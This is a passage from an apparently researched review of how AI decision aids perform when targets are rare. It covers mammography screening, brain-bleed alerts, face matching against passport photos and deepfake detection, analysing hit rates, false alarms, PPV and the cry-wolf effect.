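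The AI's cut-off affects the results even when the workflow stays the same. The Danish researchers simulated replacing the first reader with the same AI system at two cut-offs. The more liberal cut-off gave a recall rate of 3.4% and found 5.5 cancers per 1,000, while the more conservative one gave a recall rate of 2.7% and found 5.1. A screening service also cannot assume that a cut-off will work equally well at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's system ran at 12 British sites, the images or patients differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset its cut-off.

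Most of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled were simulations using past mammograms. In these simulations, radiologists had already made their decisions without seeing the AI's output, so it could not lead them to search less carefully, defer to a wrong mark or adjust their caution to a risk score. The pooled averages are therefore little help in judging how radiologists behave when they use AI.

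Studies of AI in actual use report better results. The German PRAIM study followed 463,094 women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and that the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. Ciurescu and colleagues combined PRAIM with four other non-randomised studies and found 22% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 8% to 37%). Non-randomised studies can mislead if the women or radiologists differ between the groups. For the three randomised or paired trials, the estimate was 13% more cancers with AI (interval 17% fewer to 55% more).

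MASAI was the only randomised trial among them, and one Swedish centre with mostly experienced radiologists did all its reading. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service is recruiting for EDITH, a trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, more than six times as many as took part in MASAI.

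## AI alerts for bleeding in the brain

Bleeding inside the skull can kill within hours, so a head scan that may show it is more urgent than a screening mammogram. Several companies sell AI systems that check head CT scans for blood and alert a radiologist when they find signs of it. Bleeding is more common on emergency head scans than cancer is on screening mammograms, but most emergency head scans show no bleeding, and each false alert interrupts the radiologist's work.

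### Three algorithms on the same scans

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, of which 176 (4.5%) showed bleeding. One system was from Aidoc, and the other two companies asked to stay anonymous. The last two columns of the table apply each algorithm's hit and false-alarm rates to other prevalences.

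| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV at 4.5% | PPV at 50% | PPV at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-A | 61.4% | 2.8% | 50.7% | 95.6% | 9.9% |
| AI-B | 63.6% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 11.2% |
| AI-C (Aidoc) | 90.3% | 1.0% | 80.3% | 98.9% | 30.3% |

AI-A had a high specificity of 97.2%, but it still gave false alerts on 2.8% of the 3,726 scans without bleeding, or 105 scans. It also gave 108 correct alerts, so its PPV was just over one half. If half the scans had shown bleeding, fewer than one alert in 20 would have been false, compared with nine in ten at 0.5% prevalence.

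The true hit rates are probably a little lower than the table shows. The researchers re-examined a scan only if a radiologist or an algorithm had flagged it, so an unflagged bleed counts as a correct rejection.

### Hits without false alarms

The hospital's first reader, usually a trainee on call, found 152 of the 176 bleeds, a hit rate of 86.4%, and raised 21 false alarms. Järlevi and colleagues report a hit rate of 89.8% for the first reader combined with AI-A, with the same number of false alarms. An aid that raised the hit rate without adding false alarms would help at every prevalence.

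But no radiologist saw the AI's output. They had read the scans in 2022 as part of their ordinary work, at a hospital that used none of the three systems. The researchers later added the bleeds that only the AI had found to the radiologists' answers and left out the AI's false alerts, so the number of false alarms could not rise. Järlevi and colleagues call the result an idealised upper bound and note that it leaves out alert fatigue and automation bias.

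The gain in hits is also uncertain. In the combined figures, AI-A found six bleeds that the first reader missed, but another table in the paper gives three, which would make the combined hit rate 88.1%. AI-A found 61% of all bleeds but at most a quarter of the 24 that the first reader missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

The opposite assumption is that the reader accepts every alert, as in the "either" rule. The table gives ranges because the published counts do not show how many of the AI's false alerts were on scans the reader had also wrongly called positive.

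| First reader with | Extra bleeds found | Extra false alarms if the reader accepts every alert | Crossover prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-A | 6 | 84–105 | 40–45% |
| AI-B | 3 | 73–94 | 53–60% |
| AI-C | 17 | 18–39 | 5–10% |

At the hospital's prevalence of 4.5%, accepting every alert from AI-A would lower accuracy by 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points. Accepting every alert from AI-C would lower it by about half a point at most and would find 17 more bleeds.

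Real radiologists would fall somewhere between these extremes. For AI-A to improve their accuracy at this prevalence, they would have to be at least 14 times as likely to accept a true alert as a false one. That may be achievable, because 85 of AI-A's 110 false marks were on the falx, a membrane between the two halves of the brain, or on a nearby vein, and a radiologist could soon learn to dismiss those. But blood can also collect along the falx, so the same habit could lead the radiologist to dismiss a real bleed.

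Accuracy is also a poor standard here, since a missed bleed is usually much worse than a false alarm. Järlevi and colleagues say a follow-up scan or longer observation can resolve most false alarms, but they warn that a false alarm can lead doctors to withhold blood thinners from an older patient who needs them.

### Results in a working hospital

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) studied radiologists who did see the alerts. It compared 3,716 scans read without AI to 6,238 read a few months later, when a pop-up notified the radiologists of suspected bleeds.

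| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 19.8% | 21.9% |
| Hit rate | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Average time to report a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant. It amounts to about five more false alarms per 1,000 scans without bleeding. (The abstract also gives a PPV of 99.7% with AI, which must be a misprint, because the other figures imply about 97.5%.)

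The radiologists' limited room to improve explains the lack of benefit better than low prevalence does, since about a fifth of the scans showed bleeding. The radiologists specialised in neuroradiology or emergency radiology, and without AI they missed only about ten of 735 bleeds. A trainee who misses one bleed in seven has more to gain. The software was not obviously poor either. It came from Aidoc, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, and Aidoc's algorithm was the best of the three in Stockholm. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes between the two periods could have hidden a small benefit or caused the small harm.

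The reporting times are more disappointing, because alerts might be expected to speed up urgent reports even if radiologists would have found the bleeds anyway. Alerts may save time only when they move a scan up the queue. In *Impact of a computed tomography-based...*, Kim, Jang and Oh report that after an AI system was introduced, radiologists changed the order in which they read scans and got to the bleeds sooner, with no loss of diagnostic performance.

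### What false alerts cost

*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) examined an AI tool in the US Department of Veterans Affairs' teleradiology programme, where radiologists read scans sent from distant hospitals. The prevalence of bleeding was 2.7%. The tool flagged 1,192 scans on which radiologists reported bleeding and 4,464 on which they did not, giving a PPV of 21.1%. The PPV was low partly because bleeding was rare and partly because the tool had a false-alarm rate of 7.9%. AI-A, which has a lower false-alarm rate, would have had a PPV of about 38% at the same prevalence.

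Scans with a false alert took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for scans with neither an alert nor a bleed. Across all the false alerts, that difference adds up to about 77 hours. The alerts may not have caused all of this extra time, because scans that trigger false alerts may also be slower to read without the software.

Radiologists were 49 seconds faster on bleeds that the AI flagged than on bleeds it missed. Even if the AI caused the whole difference, it saved only about 16 hours. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues conclude that the inefficiency may outweigh the benefits where volume is high and prevalence is low.

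Whether the alerts are worth the added reading time depends on how many bleeds the tool catches that radiologists would otherwise miss, which the study did not measure. If radiologists working alone miss 5% of bleeds and the tool flags three quarters of those, there would be about 75 false alerts for each additional bleed caught. Those alerts would add about 78 minutes of reading time, which seems worthwhile. If radiologists miss only 1.4%, as they did in Savage's study, the added time rises to about four and a half hours per additional bleed caught. It would be longer still if the tool tended to miss the same bleeds as the radiologists, as AI-A did.

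### What radiologists think of the alerts

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in a national teleradiology practice for *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*. According to RSNA's *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (2024), the tool was CINA version 1.0, the same tool as in the reading-time study.

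| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| False alerts are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI identifies most bleeds correctly | 32.3% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
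| I examine a scan less thoroughly if the AI calls it negative | 6.2% |

Fewer than a third agreed that the tool identified most bleeds, although it had found about three quarters of them in the earlier study. Del Gaizo and colleagues relate the radiologists' dissatisfaction to an "accuracy paradox", in which false discoveries (alerts that turn out to be wrong) can make an accurate system seem inaccurate when positive cases are rare. The term comes from *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, a study by Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues of software that detects blocked arteries in suspected strokes. CINA classified 91.7% of scans correctly, but radiologists notice the alerts, and nearly four in five of those were false.

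The survey measured opinions and did not test whether radiologists dismissed true alerts, missed more bleeds or read more slowly. Del Gaizo and colleagues rely on earlier research for their claim that repeated false alerts can desensitise people. A single survey also cannot show that false alerts caused the distrust, since some radiologists complained that the AI's output arrived late or exposed them to legal risk. The 6.2% who reported reading less thoroughly may be an underestimate, because few professionals like to admit that.

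Radiologists' low trust in conflicting alerts may also be reasonable. If they miss 5% of bleeds, only about one in 76 alerts on scans they consider negative would be right, so accepting one without checking it would be unwise. But these are also the only alerts that can reveal a missed bleed, so a radiologist who stops looking at them is interrupted by the tool without benefiting from it.

### When people stop responding

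People who rely too much on an aid miss cases it fails to flag. Frequent false alerts lead to the opposite failure, the "cry-wolf effect", in which people miss cases the aid does flag.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied this effect in a simulated chemical plant. Students decided whether to rework containers while doing arithmetic. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and gave false alarms on 40% of the good ones. Only the prevalence of faults differed between groups, from about 5% to 82%, so the PPV ranged from 10% to 90%.

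By the second half of the first experiment, students acted on nearly all alarms when the PPV was 70% or 90%, but on only about 16% when it was 10%. Since they had no way to check which alarms were true, the 10% group would have reworked only about 13% of the faulty containers, even though the alarm caught 80%. Ignoring most alarms was still reasonable for this group, because both kinds of error lost the same number of points and nine out of ten of their alarms were false.

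Many people respond to a share of alarms instead of all or none. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of 138 students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If people cannot tell true alarms from false ones, this is a poor compromise. When a quarter of alarms are true, responding to a random quarter is right 62.5% of the time, while ignoring them all is right 75% of the time.

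The effect nearly vanished when Manzey's team let students check each alarm. A check took about eight seconds and always showed whether the alarm was correct. Even at a PPV of 10%, students checked almost every alarm, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. Almost doubling the time a check took changed little. But when the team added a third task, students in the 10% PPV group began to ignore alarms again, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them.

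Radiologists can check an alert by looking at the scan again, and the extra minute they spent on falsely flagged scans suggests that many do. That is a reason to expect a weaker cry-wolf effect than in the first experiment. But a second look doesn't always show whether a faint bleed is real, and a teleradiologist with a long queue may be more like the students with three tasks.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. The monitor alarms needed no action 87% of the time in intensive care and 99% of the time on the general ward. Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had set off more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. This evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret, because the study was too small to adjust for workload or for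 how ill the patients were.

Nurses did not treat all alarms alike, however. In a later study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) found an average response time of more than ten minutes. The average was 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal heart rhythm, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. When overall PPV is low, clinicians may therefore be more likely to keep responding to alerts that show how urgent or certain they are than to alerts that always look the same.

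Results from other tasks are mixed. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* compared two AI aids in about 3,000 colonoscopy patients. Both aids detected every lesion, but only the one with fewer false alerts significantly improved doctors' detection of precancerous growths. A significant result for only one aid does not prove that the two differ. In a driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both high-reliability and low-reliability warnings.

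There is little direct evidence on whether AI alerts for brain bleeding produce a cry-wolf effect. The teleradiology records cannot be used to detect one, because the radiologist's report is the standard for judging each alert, so a true alert that a radiologist wrongly dismissed would be counted as false. Savage's team used a separate panel to check disagreements between radiologists and the AI, and found no fall in the hit rate. But with a prevalence of 21.9% and the error rates that Aidoc's algorithm had in Stockholm, about 96% of the alerts would have been true, so those radiologists had little reason to start ignoring them.

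## Matching faces to identity photographs

Border officers also look for something rare when they check whether a traveller's face matches the passport photograph. *You shall not pass*, a set of experiments on fake IDs, includes a guess that fewer than 1% of passengers present one. Checking for forgery often doesn't help, because impostors may carry a genuine document that belongs to someone who looks like them, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

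Matching faces to photographs is difficult, even for passport officers. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with the people in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. They were no more accurate than students, and longer experience did not help.

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the two lists are, and classifies the pair as a match if the score reaches a threshold (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used Facenet, an openly available AI model, in their experiments for *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Given about 100 matching pairs and about 100 mismatched pairs, Facenet classified six of the mismatched pairs as matches and eight of the matching pairs as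 mismatches. At those error rates, if 1% of travellers were impostors, only about one in nine of the mismatches it reported would be real.

Since the officer is looking for impostors, a mismatch is the positive case. A hit is catching an impostor, and a false alarm is challenging an honest traveller. An officer who becomes more willing to say "match" therefore has a more conservative criterion. Face-matching researchers often count a correct "match" as the hit, so Kokje's team calls the same shift "liberal".

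### Rare impostors without AI

Researchers disagree about whether people miss a larger share of mismatches when these are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatches at 50% prevalence and nearly half at 10%. But *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* lists studies that found no effect, including one from 2010 in which people detected mismatches equally well at 2% and 50% prevalence.

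Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papesh and Goldinger told people whether each decision was correct, while the studies that found no effect on accuracy did not. This fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback strengthens the low-prevalence effect.

Whether prevalence appears to affect performance also depends on the measure. Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, tested 208 people without AI. Mismatches made up 50% of the pairs for half the participants and 20% for the rest. Participants knew the rate but got no feedback. On the same 40 pairs, half of them mismatches, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′, but the 20% group said "same" much more often.

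Kokje's team counts this study among those in which mismatch frequency did not affect accuracy. But if people say "same" more often and their d′ does not change, they miss more mismatches and raise fewer false alarms. In a balanced set of 40 pairs, the two changes can cancel out in overall accuracy.

*A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, by Baker, Mondloch and colleagues, cites work which found that people who are worse at matching faces shift further towards answering "match" when matches are common. To maximise their accuracy, they should. In the paper's first experiment, participants had an average d′ of 1.73 with photographs taken about 15 minutes apart, and 0.97 with everyday photographs taken on different days. If 10% of cases were impostors, a person with a d′ of 1.73 who maximised accuracy would catch 34% of them. A person with a d′ of 0.97 would catch only 4%, so maximising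 accuracy is a poor goal for a border officer.

### AI advice when mismatches are common

In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 94 people recruited through universities judged 192 pairs of faces, about half of them mismatches. They worked without AI in one block of 48 pairs and saw Facenet's real predictions in the other three. The researchers told participants that the AI was 95% accurate in one of these three blocks and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in the third. Its true accuracy was about 93% throughout.

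In their statistical model, a typical person judging a typical pair was right about 92% of the time without AI and 93% to 94% with it. The improvement was statistically clear when people thought the AI was 95% accurate or had no accuracy figure, but not when they thought it was 70% accurate.

When the AI was wrong, people did worse than their unaided average. Some of this drop may have occurred because those faces were harder to match. The AI made all its mistakes on 14 pairs, and Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the same pairs tend to be hard for both people and software.

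Showing the prediction later might protect people from such mistakes. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, gave 86 people three blocks of 40 pairs. One block had no AI, one showed the prediction with the faces, and one showed it only if it contradicted the person's first answer, like the second reader in Wolfe's experiments. People did better in both AI blocks than without AI. With the second reader they were 93.2% accurate, slightly above the AI's own 92.5%.

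The published percentages imply that about 64% of the second reader's objections were correct. People accepted about 59% of the correct objections and only 16% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

That is encouraging, but it does not show what would happen if impostors were rare. The result would depend on which objections people accepted, as with Wolfe's second reader. The published results do not separate objections to "match" answers from objections to "mismatch" answers, so they are not enough to calculate a crossover prevalence.

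### AI advice when mismatches are rare

The second experiment in the January study by Kokje and colleagues varied the prevalence of mismatches. Seventy-eight people judged three blocks of 40 face pairs each, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs were mismatches. They always saw the AI's prediction, but nobody told them how common mismatches were or whether their answers were right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, but people clearly favoured answering "match" in the 10% and 5% blocks.

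The researchers conclude that mismatch frequency did not affect performance. Because everyone in this experiment had AI, the result does not refute the reversal, which concerns the difference between performance with and without AI.

Suppose people were 90% accurate with AI at both 50% and 10% mismatch prevalence. The unaided person from the earlier examples, with a d′ of 2 and the best criterion for each prevalence, would be 84% accurate at 50% prevalence and 93% accurate at 10%. The AI would then have raised accuracy by six points at 50% prevalence and lowered it by three at 10%. If unaided people were instead less accurate at 10% prevalence than at 50%, the AI would have helped more at 10%.

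The AI's own ability to catch impostors also varied between blocks. It made three mistakes in each block, but the split between missed impostors and genuine matches wrongly flagged as impostors differed.

| | 50% mismatches | 10% mismatches | 5% mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches in the block | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Mismatches the AI missed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI's false alarms | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AI's hit rate | 90% | 75% | 50% |
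| AI's accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of always saying "match" | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| People more accurate than the AI, of 78 | 13 | 26 | 29 |

In the 5% block, a person could beat the AI's accuracy by saying "match" every time and catching no impostors, so the last row does not show that people worked better with the AI when impostors were rare. The 49 people who did not beat the AI would all have scored higher by doing this. Beating the AI is also not evidence that it helped, because in the first experiment 30 of the 94 people beat its accuracy in the block where they worked without it.

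The rare blocks also contained too few mismatches to measure how many impostors people miss. The researchers' model implies that a typical person missed 13% of typical mismatches in the 50% block, 36% in the 10% block and 13% in the 5% block. The difference between the 50% and 10% blocks was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Each block used different faces, so the four mismatches in the 10% block may have been harder to spot, and one unusually easy pair could have hidden a higher miss rate in the 5% block.

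Even if the rise from 13% to 36% were real, it would lower overall accuracy in the 10% block by only about 2.3 percentage points. Slightly fewer false alarms on the 36 matching pairs would offset that loss.

The reason people leaned towards "match" is also unclear. They may have noticed that most pairs looked alike, or they may have followed the AI, which labelled 21 pairs "match" in the 50% block, 35 in the 10% block and 37 in the 5% block. A group working without AI would have helped separate these explanations.

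### An AI that made no mistakes

Mueller and colleagues had participants judge 160 pairs, 16 of them mismatches (10% prevalence), answering each pair first alone and then with the AI's output. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the AI had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. It made no mistakes on these pairs. One group of 54 saw the AI's similarity scores, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

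The AI improved accuracy and d′ by similar amounts in both groups. People saw every pair a second time when they got the AI's output. The second look might have helped by itself, but Baker and Bindemann note that repeating a face-matching task often brings no improvement. An aid can therefore help when mismatches are rare.

This is a very favourable test, though, because an AI that is always right disagrees only with wrong answers, so switching to its answer cannot lower accuracy at any prevalence. Even so, nobody reached 100%, because people often overruled the AI. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) describes a similar loss in the same researchers' earlier work, where people using a simulated system were on average less accurate than the system alone.

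How the AI presented its answer affected people's criterion. Those who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned more towards "match" than those who saw a score, even in the answers they gave before seeing the AI's output for a pair. The difference appeared within the first 40 pairs. Mueller's team thinks that people learned to expect matches after a long run of "match" messages, while those who saw scores could tell that the AI was less certain when a score was close to the threshold.

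Another 111 people worked without AI. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the group who saw only "match" or "mismatch", but they leaned more towards "match" than the group who saw scores. The scores may therefore have reduced a bias that people have without AI. Mueller's team recommends showing scores to users, which seems reasonable, although in the third experiment of the January study, adding a score to a "match" or "mismatch" prediction did not help people resist wrong predictions.

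### The design that would test the reversal

The experiments each cover part of the question.

| Experiment | Share of mismatches | People without AI | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokje and colleagues, January, first experiment | About 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Kokje and colleagues, January, second experiment | 50%, 10%, 5% | No | Yes |
| Baker and Bindemann, third experiment | 50%, 20% | Yes | No |
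| Mueller and colleagues | 10% | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the gain in the first row with the gain in the last would not answer this question, because Facenet made mistakes while the AI in Mueller's experiments did not, and the people and photographs were also different.

A proper test would have some people work with AI and others without it at each prevalence, while keeping the AI's hit and false-alarm rates constant. It would show a reversal if AI raised accuracy at 50% prevalence and lowered it at 10%. A smaller gain at 10% would show only that the AI had become less useful.

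Researchers could vary prevalence while measuring performance on the same faces. Everyone would judge the same 60 pairs, 10 of them mismatches, mixed with 40 others. Prevalence would be 50% if those 40 were all mismatches and 10% if they were all matches. The researchers could then measure hit and false-alarm rates on the 60 shared pairs, as Baker and Bindemann did with their 40 shared pairs, and use the formula from the worked example to calculate the change in accuracy at each prevalence.

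Ten mismatches are too few to represent impostors in general, so the researchers should draw several sets of shared pairs from a larger collection and use each set in all four conditions. With 100 people per condition, they would have 1,000 judgements of shared mismatches in each. An AI with a 90% hit rate would miss the mismatch in about 100 of those, which should be enough to show whether people catch the impostors it misses.

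## Detecting fabricated videos and false claims

In this setting, a positive case is a fake video or a false claim. A miss means accepting one, and a false alarm means rejecting a real video or a true claim. The share of online videos that are fake, or of claims that are false, is hard to measure and can change quickly. Fakes also improve, so a hit rate measured one year may not hold the next.

### Rare deepfakes, with and without feedback

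A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with deep learning. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024), Josephs, Fosco and Oliva asked people to judge whether silent 12-second clips of faces were deepfakes. About 180 people were tested at each prevalence of deepfakes. Each person judged 100 clips and learned after every answer whether it was right.

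| | 50% fakes | 20% fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 73.3% | 54.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 28% | 16% |
| d′ | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Criterion | −0.01 | 0.48 |

The hit rate fell by 1.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect. The criterion rose by 1.66 standard deviations, meaning that people became more willing to accept a video as real. Their ability to tell fake videos from real ones (d′) did not change significantly.

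If participants cared only about accuracy, they should have shifted their criterion further toward calling videos real. With a d′ of 1.19, the best criterion at 20% prevalence is about 1.16, at which they would catch only 28% of the fakes. They were actually about 78% accurate, slightly worse than the 80% they would have scored by calling every video real.

Josephs and colleagues suggest that crowds cope better with low prevalence, because a majority vote classified 84% of videos correctly at 50% prevalence and 82% at 20%. But if a fifth of the videos behind the 82% figure were fake, calling every video real would have scored 80%, so the vote could have missed most of the fakes.

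In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found no significant effect of the base rate on how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones. Only the third of their five experiments, with 1,006 of the 2,215 participants, varied the base rate. Each participant in it judged 20 speeches by Joe Biden or Donald Trump, of which either 4 or 16 were fake.

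Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people's readiness to say "fake" did. When fakes were rare, people caught 5.8 percentage points more of them but also wrongly called 7.2 points more of the real speeches fake. In a balanced set, those changes would nearly cancel out, as in Baker and Bindemann's face-matching experiment. Josephs's team found a shift in the opposite direction.

| | Josephs and colleagues | Groh and colleagues, third experiment |
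|---|---|---|
| Material | Silent clips of faces | Political speeches as text, audio or video |
| Prevalences | 50%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Feedback | After every answer | None until the end |
| Hit rate when fakes were rarer | 18.5 points lower | 5.8 points higher |
| False-alarm rate when fakes were rarer | 12 points lower | 7.2 points higher |

Feedback may explain the difference, because the low-prevalence effect can disappear or reverse without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that people who had just finished a low-prevalence block with feedback remained more conservative in the next block.

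The size of the change in prevalence doesn't explain the opposite shifts well. Caruso and colleagues found that larger differences in prevalence produce larger conservative shifts, yet Groh's team used a difference twice as large and found a shift in the other direction. The material could still matter, since people know how Trump and Biden usually talk. Neither team varied feedback and prevalence together, so the feedback explanation remains untested for deepfakes.

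People scrolling through videos rarely get feedback, so Groh's experiment is the closer match in that respect. But they also aren't asked to look for fakes. In the fifth experiment, 200 people wrote what came to mind about each speech, and they voiced suspicion of 32% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. In the second experiment, where participants were asked directly about authenticity, they caught 72% of the same kind of fakes and doubted 14% of the real speeches. Some people in the fifth experiment may have had doubts they didn't write down, but the 40-point gap in detecting fakes is much larger than the effect of prevalence in either study.

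### Warnings that were always right

Josephs's team also tested software that finds flaws in a fake video and exaggerates them, so that the face ripples and warps. Separate groups who did the same task with these distorted fakes caught 95.1% of them at 50% prevalence and 94.9% at 20%, with false-alarm rates of 3% and 2%. Compared with people who saw ordinary fakes, their accuracy was about 23 points higher at 50% prevalence and 19 points higher at 20%. Their d′ improved by 4.67 and 4.79 standard deviations.

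So this aid helped even when fakes were rarer. But the researchers distorted every fake and no real videos, which meant the aid never made a mistake. As with the perfect face-matching AI in Mueller's experiments, there were no false alarms that could have reversed the benefit. Software in ordinary use would also distort some real videos, and people would probably reject most of those.

The team tested written warnings only at 50% prevalence. In that study, 298 people rated each of 60 videos, saw a prediction that was always correct, and could then change their rating. Some read the prediction in a sentence, while others saw the video again, with the face distorted if the video was fake. Both kinds of warning moved people towards the correct answer on fakes. Distortion led to higher final accuracy than text on fakes of medium and high difficulty, but not on easy ones.

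Even with the distortion, people were right about only 64.4% of the fakes. One reason may be that they got no feedback, so they could not learn that a rippling face always meant a fake. The researchers had also left out the easiest fakes.

A search found no experiment that varied the prevalence of fakes, gave people an AI detector that made mistakes, and included an unaided group. Face matching research also lacks this crossed design. In the deepfake data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI made realistic errors and was 78% accurate, but half of the 54 videos were fake.

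### Newer fakes

These detection rates reflect the fakes available at the time and depend on how the fakes were made. In Groh's second experiment, people caught 83% of fake speeches voiced by an actor but only 72% of those voiced by speech software.

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, list earlier studies of fake videos in which people's accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. In their own first study, they showed 2,203 students 200 photographs of faces, half of them fake. The students did no better than chance, while AI programs were up to 97% accurate, according to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*. With videos, however, people were right about two thirds of the time and the programs performed at chance.

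The 97% is a best case, because the fake photographs came from StyleGAN2, an older image generator. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, tested detectors and 271 people on videos made with a range of methods, including newer ones. Many of the detectors did much worse on the modern fakes, and people did poorly on the best of those fakes. A platform therefore cannot assume that a detector's published hit rate applies to the fakes its users see now.

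### Telling people about false alarms

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of 390. The participants judged photographs of faces, half of them synthetic, with labels they thought came from two AI systems. The researchers told them that one system wrongly labelled 3% of real images as synthetic and the other 30%, but there was no AI, and both sets of labels were wrong half the time.

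Some participants first read about harms from deepfakes, such as fake kidnappings. The table shows how often people followed each kind of label.

| | "Synthetic", 3% system | "Synthetic", 30% system | "Real", 3% system | "Real", 30% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not read about harms | 59% | 53% | 67% | 74% |
| Read about harms | 57% | 63% | 70% | 72% |

The top row makes sense if people assumed that the two systems were equally good at telling real images from fake ones but had different cut-offs. If d′ were 2 and half the images were fake, a "synthetic" label would be right 95% of the time from the 3% system and 76% from the 30% system. A "real" label would be right 68% of the time from the 3% system and 91% from the 30% system.

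People who had read about harms followed "synthetic" labels more often when the labels came from the 30% system. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these people preferred too many warnings to too few. But reading about harms did not raise their reported sense of risk, so this explanation is doubtful. The experiment had no unaided group and did not vary prevalence, so it cannot show whether labels help or hurt.

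### How many genuine videos a detector flags

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 videos are fake and that a detector catches 90% of them. The table uses the two false-alarm rates from Zhou's experiment. All of these rates are illustrative.

| False-alarm rate | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine videos flagged | Genuine videos flagged per fake caught | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90 | 297 | 3.3 | 23% |
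| 30% | 90 | 2,970 | 33 | 3% |

At 50% prevalence, the detector with a 3% false-alarm rate would flag one genuine video for every 30 fakes it caught. If prevalence fell from 1% to 0.1%, it would flag 33 genuine videos for every fake it caught. If better fakes halved the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the number of genuine videos flagged per fake caught would double.

The platform could ask people to review the flagged videos before acting against them. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 23% of those videos would be fake, close to the lower prevalence in Josephs's experiment. If reviewers had the hit and false-alarm rates from that condition, they would confirm about 49 of the 90 fakes and mistake about 48 of the 297 genuine videos for fakes. Without review, the platform would act against 41 more fakes and about 250 more genuine videos. It should skip the review only if it considers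 a missed fake more than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

The review would remove fewer false alarms if the detector and the reviewer tended to mistake the same genuine videos, such as blurry ones, for fabricated ones.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Another way to use an AI is to let it decide some cases alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with claims based on Wikipedia, 34.6% of which were false. Participants knew this share, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, GPT-4o (a 2024 language model), had no web access. It estimated the probability that each claim was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such claims were true.

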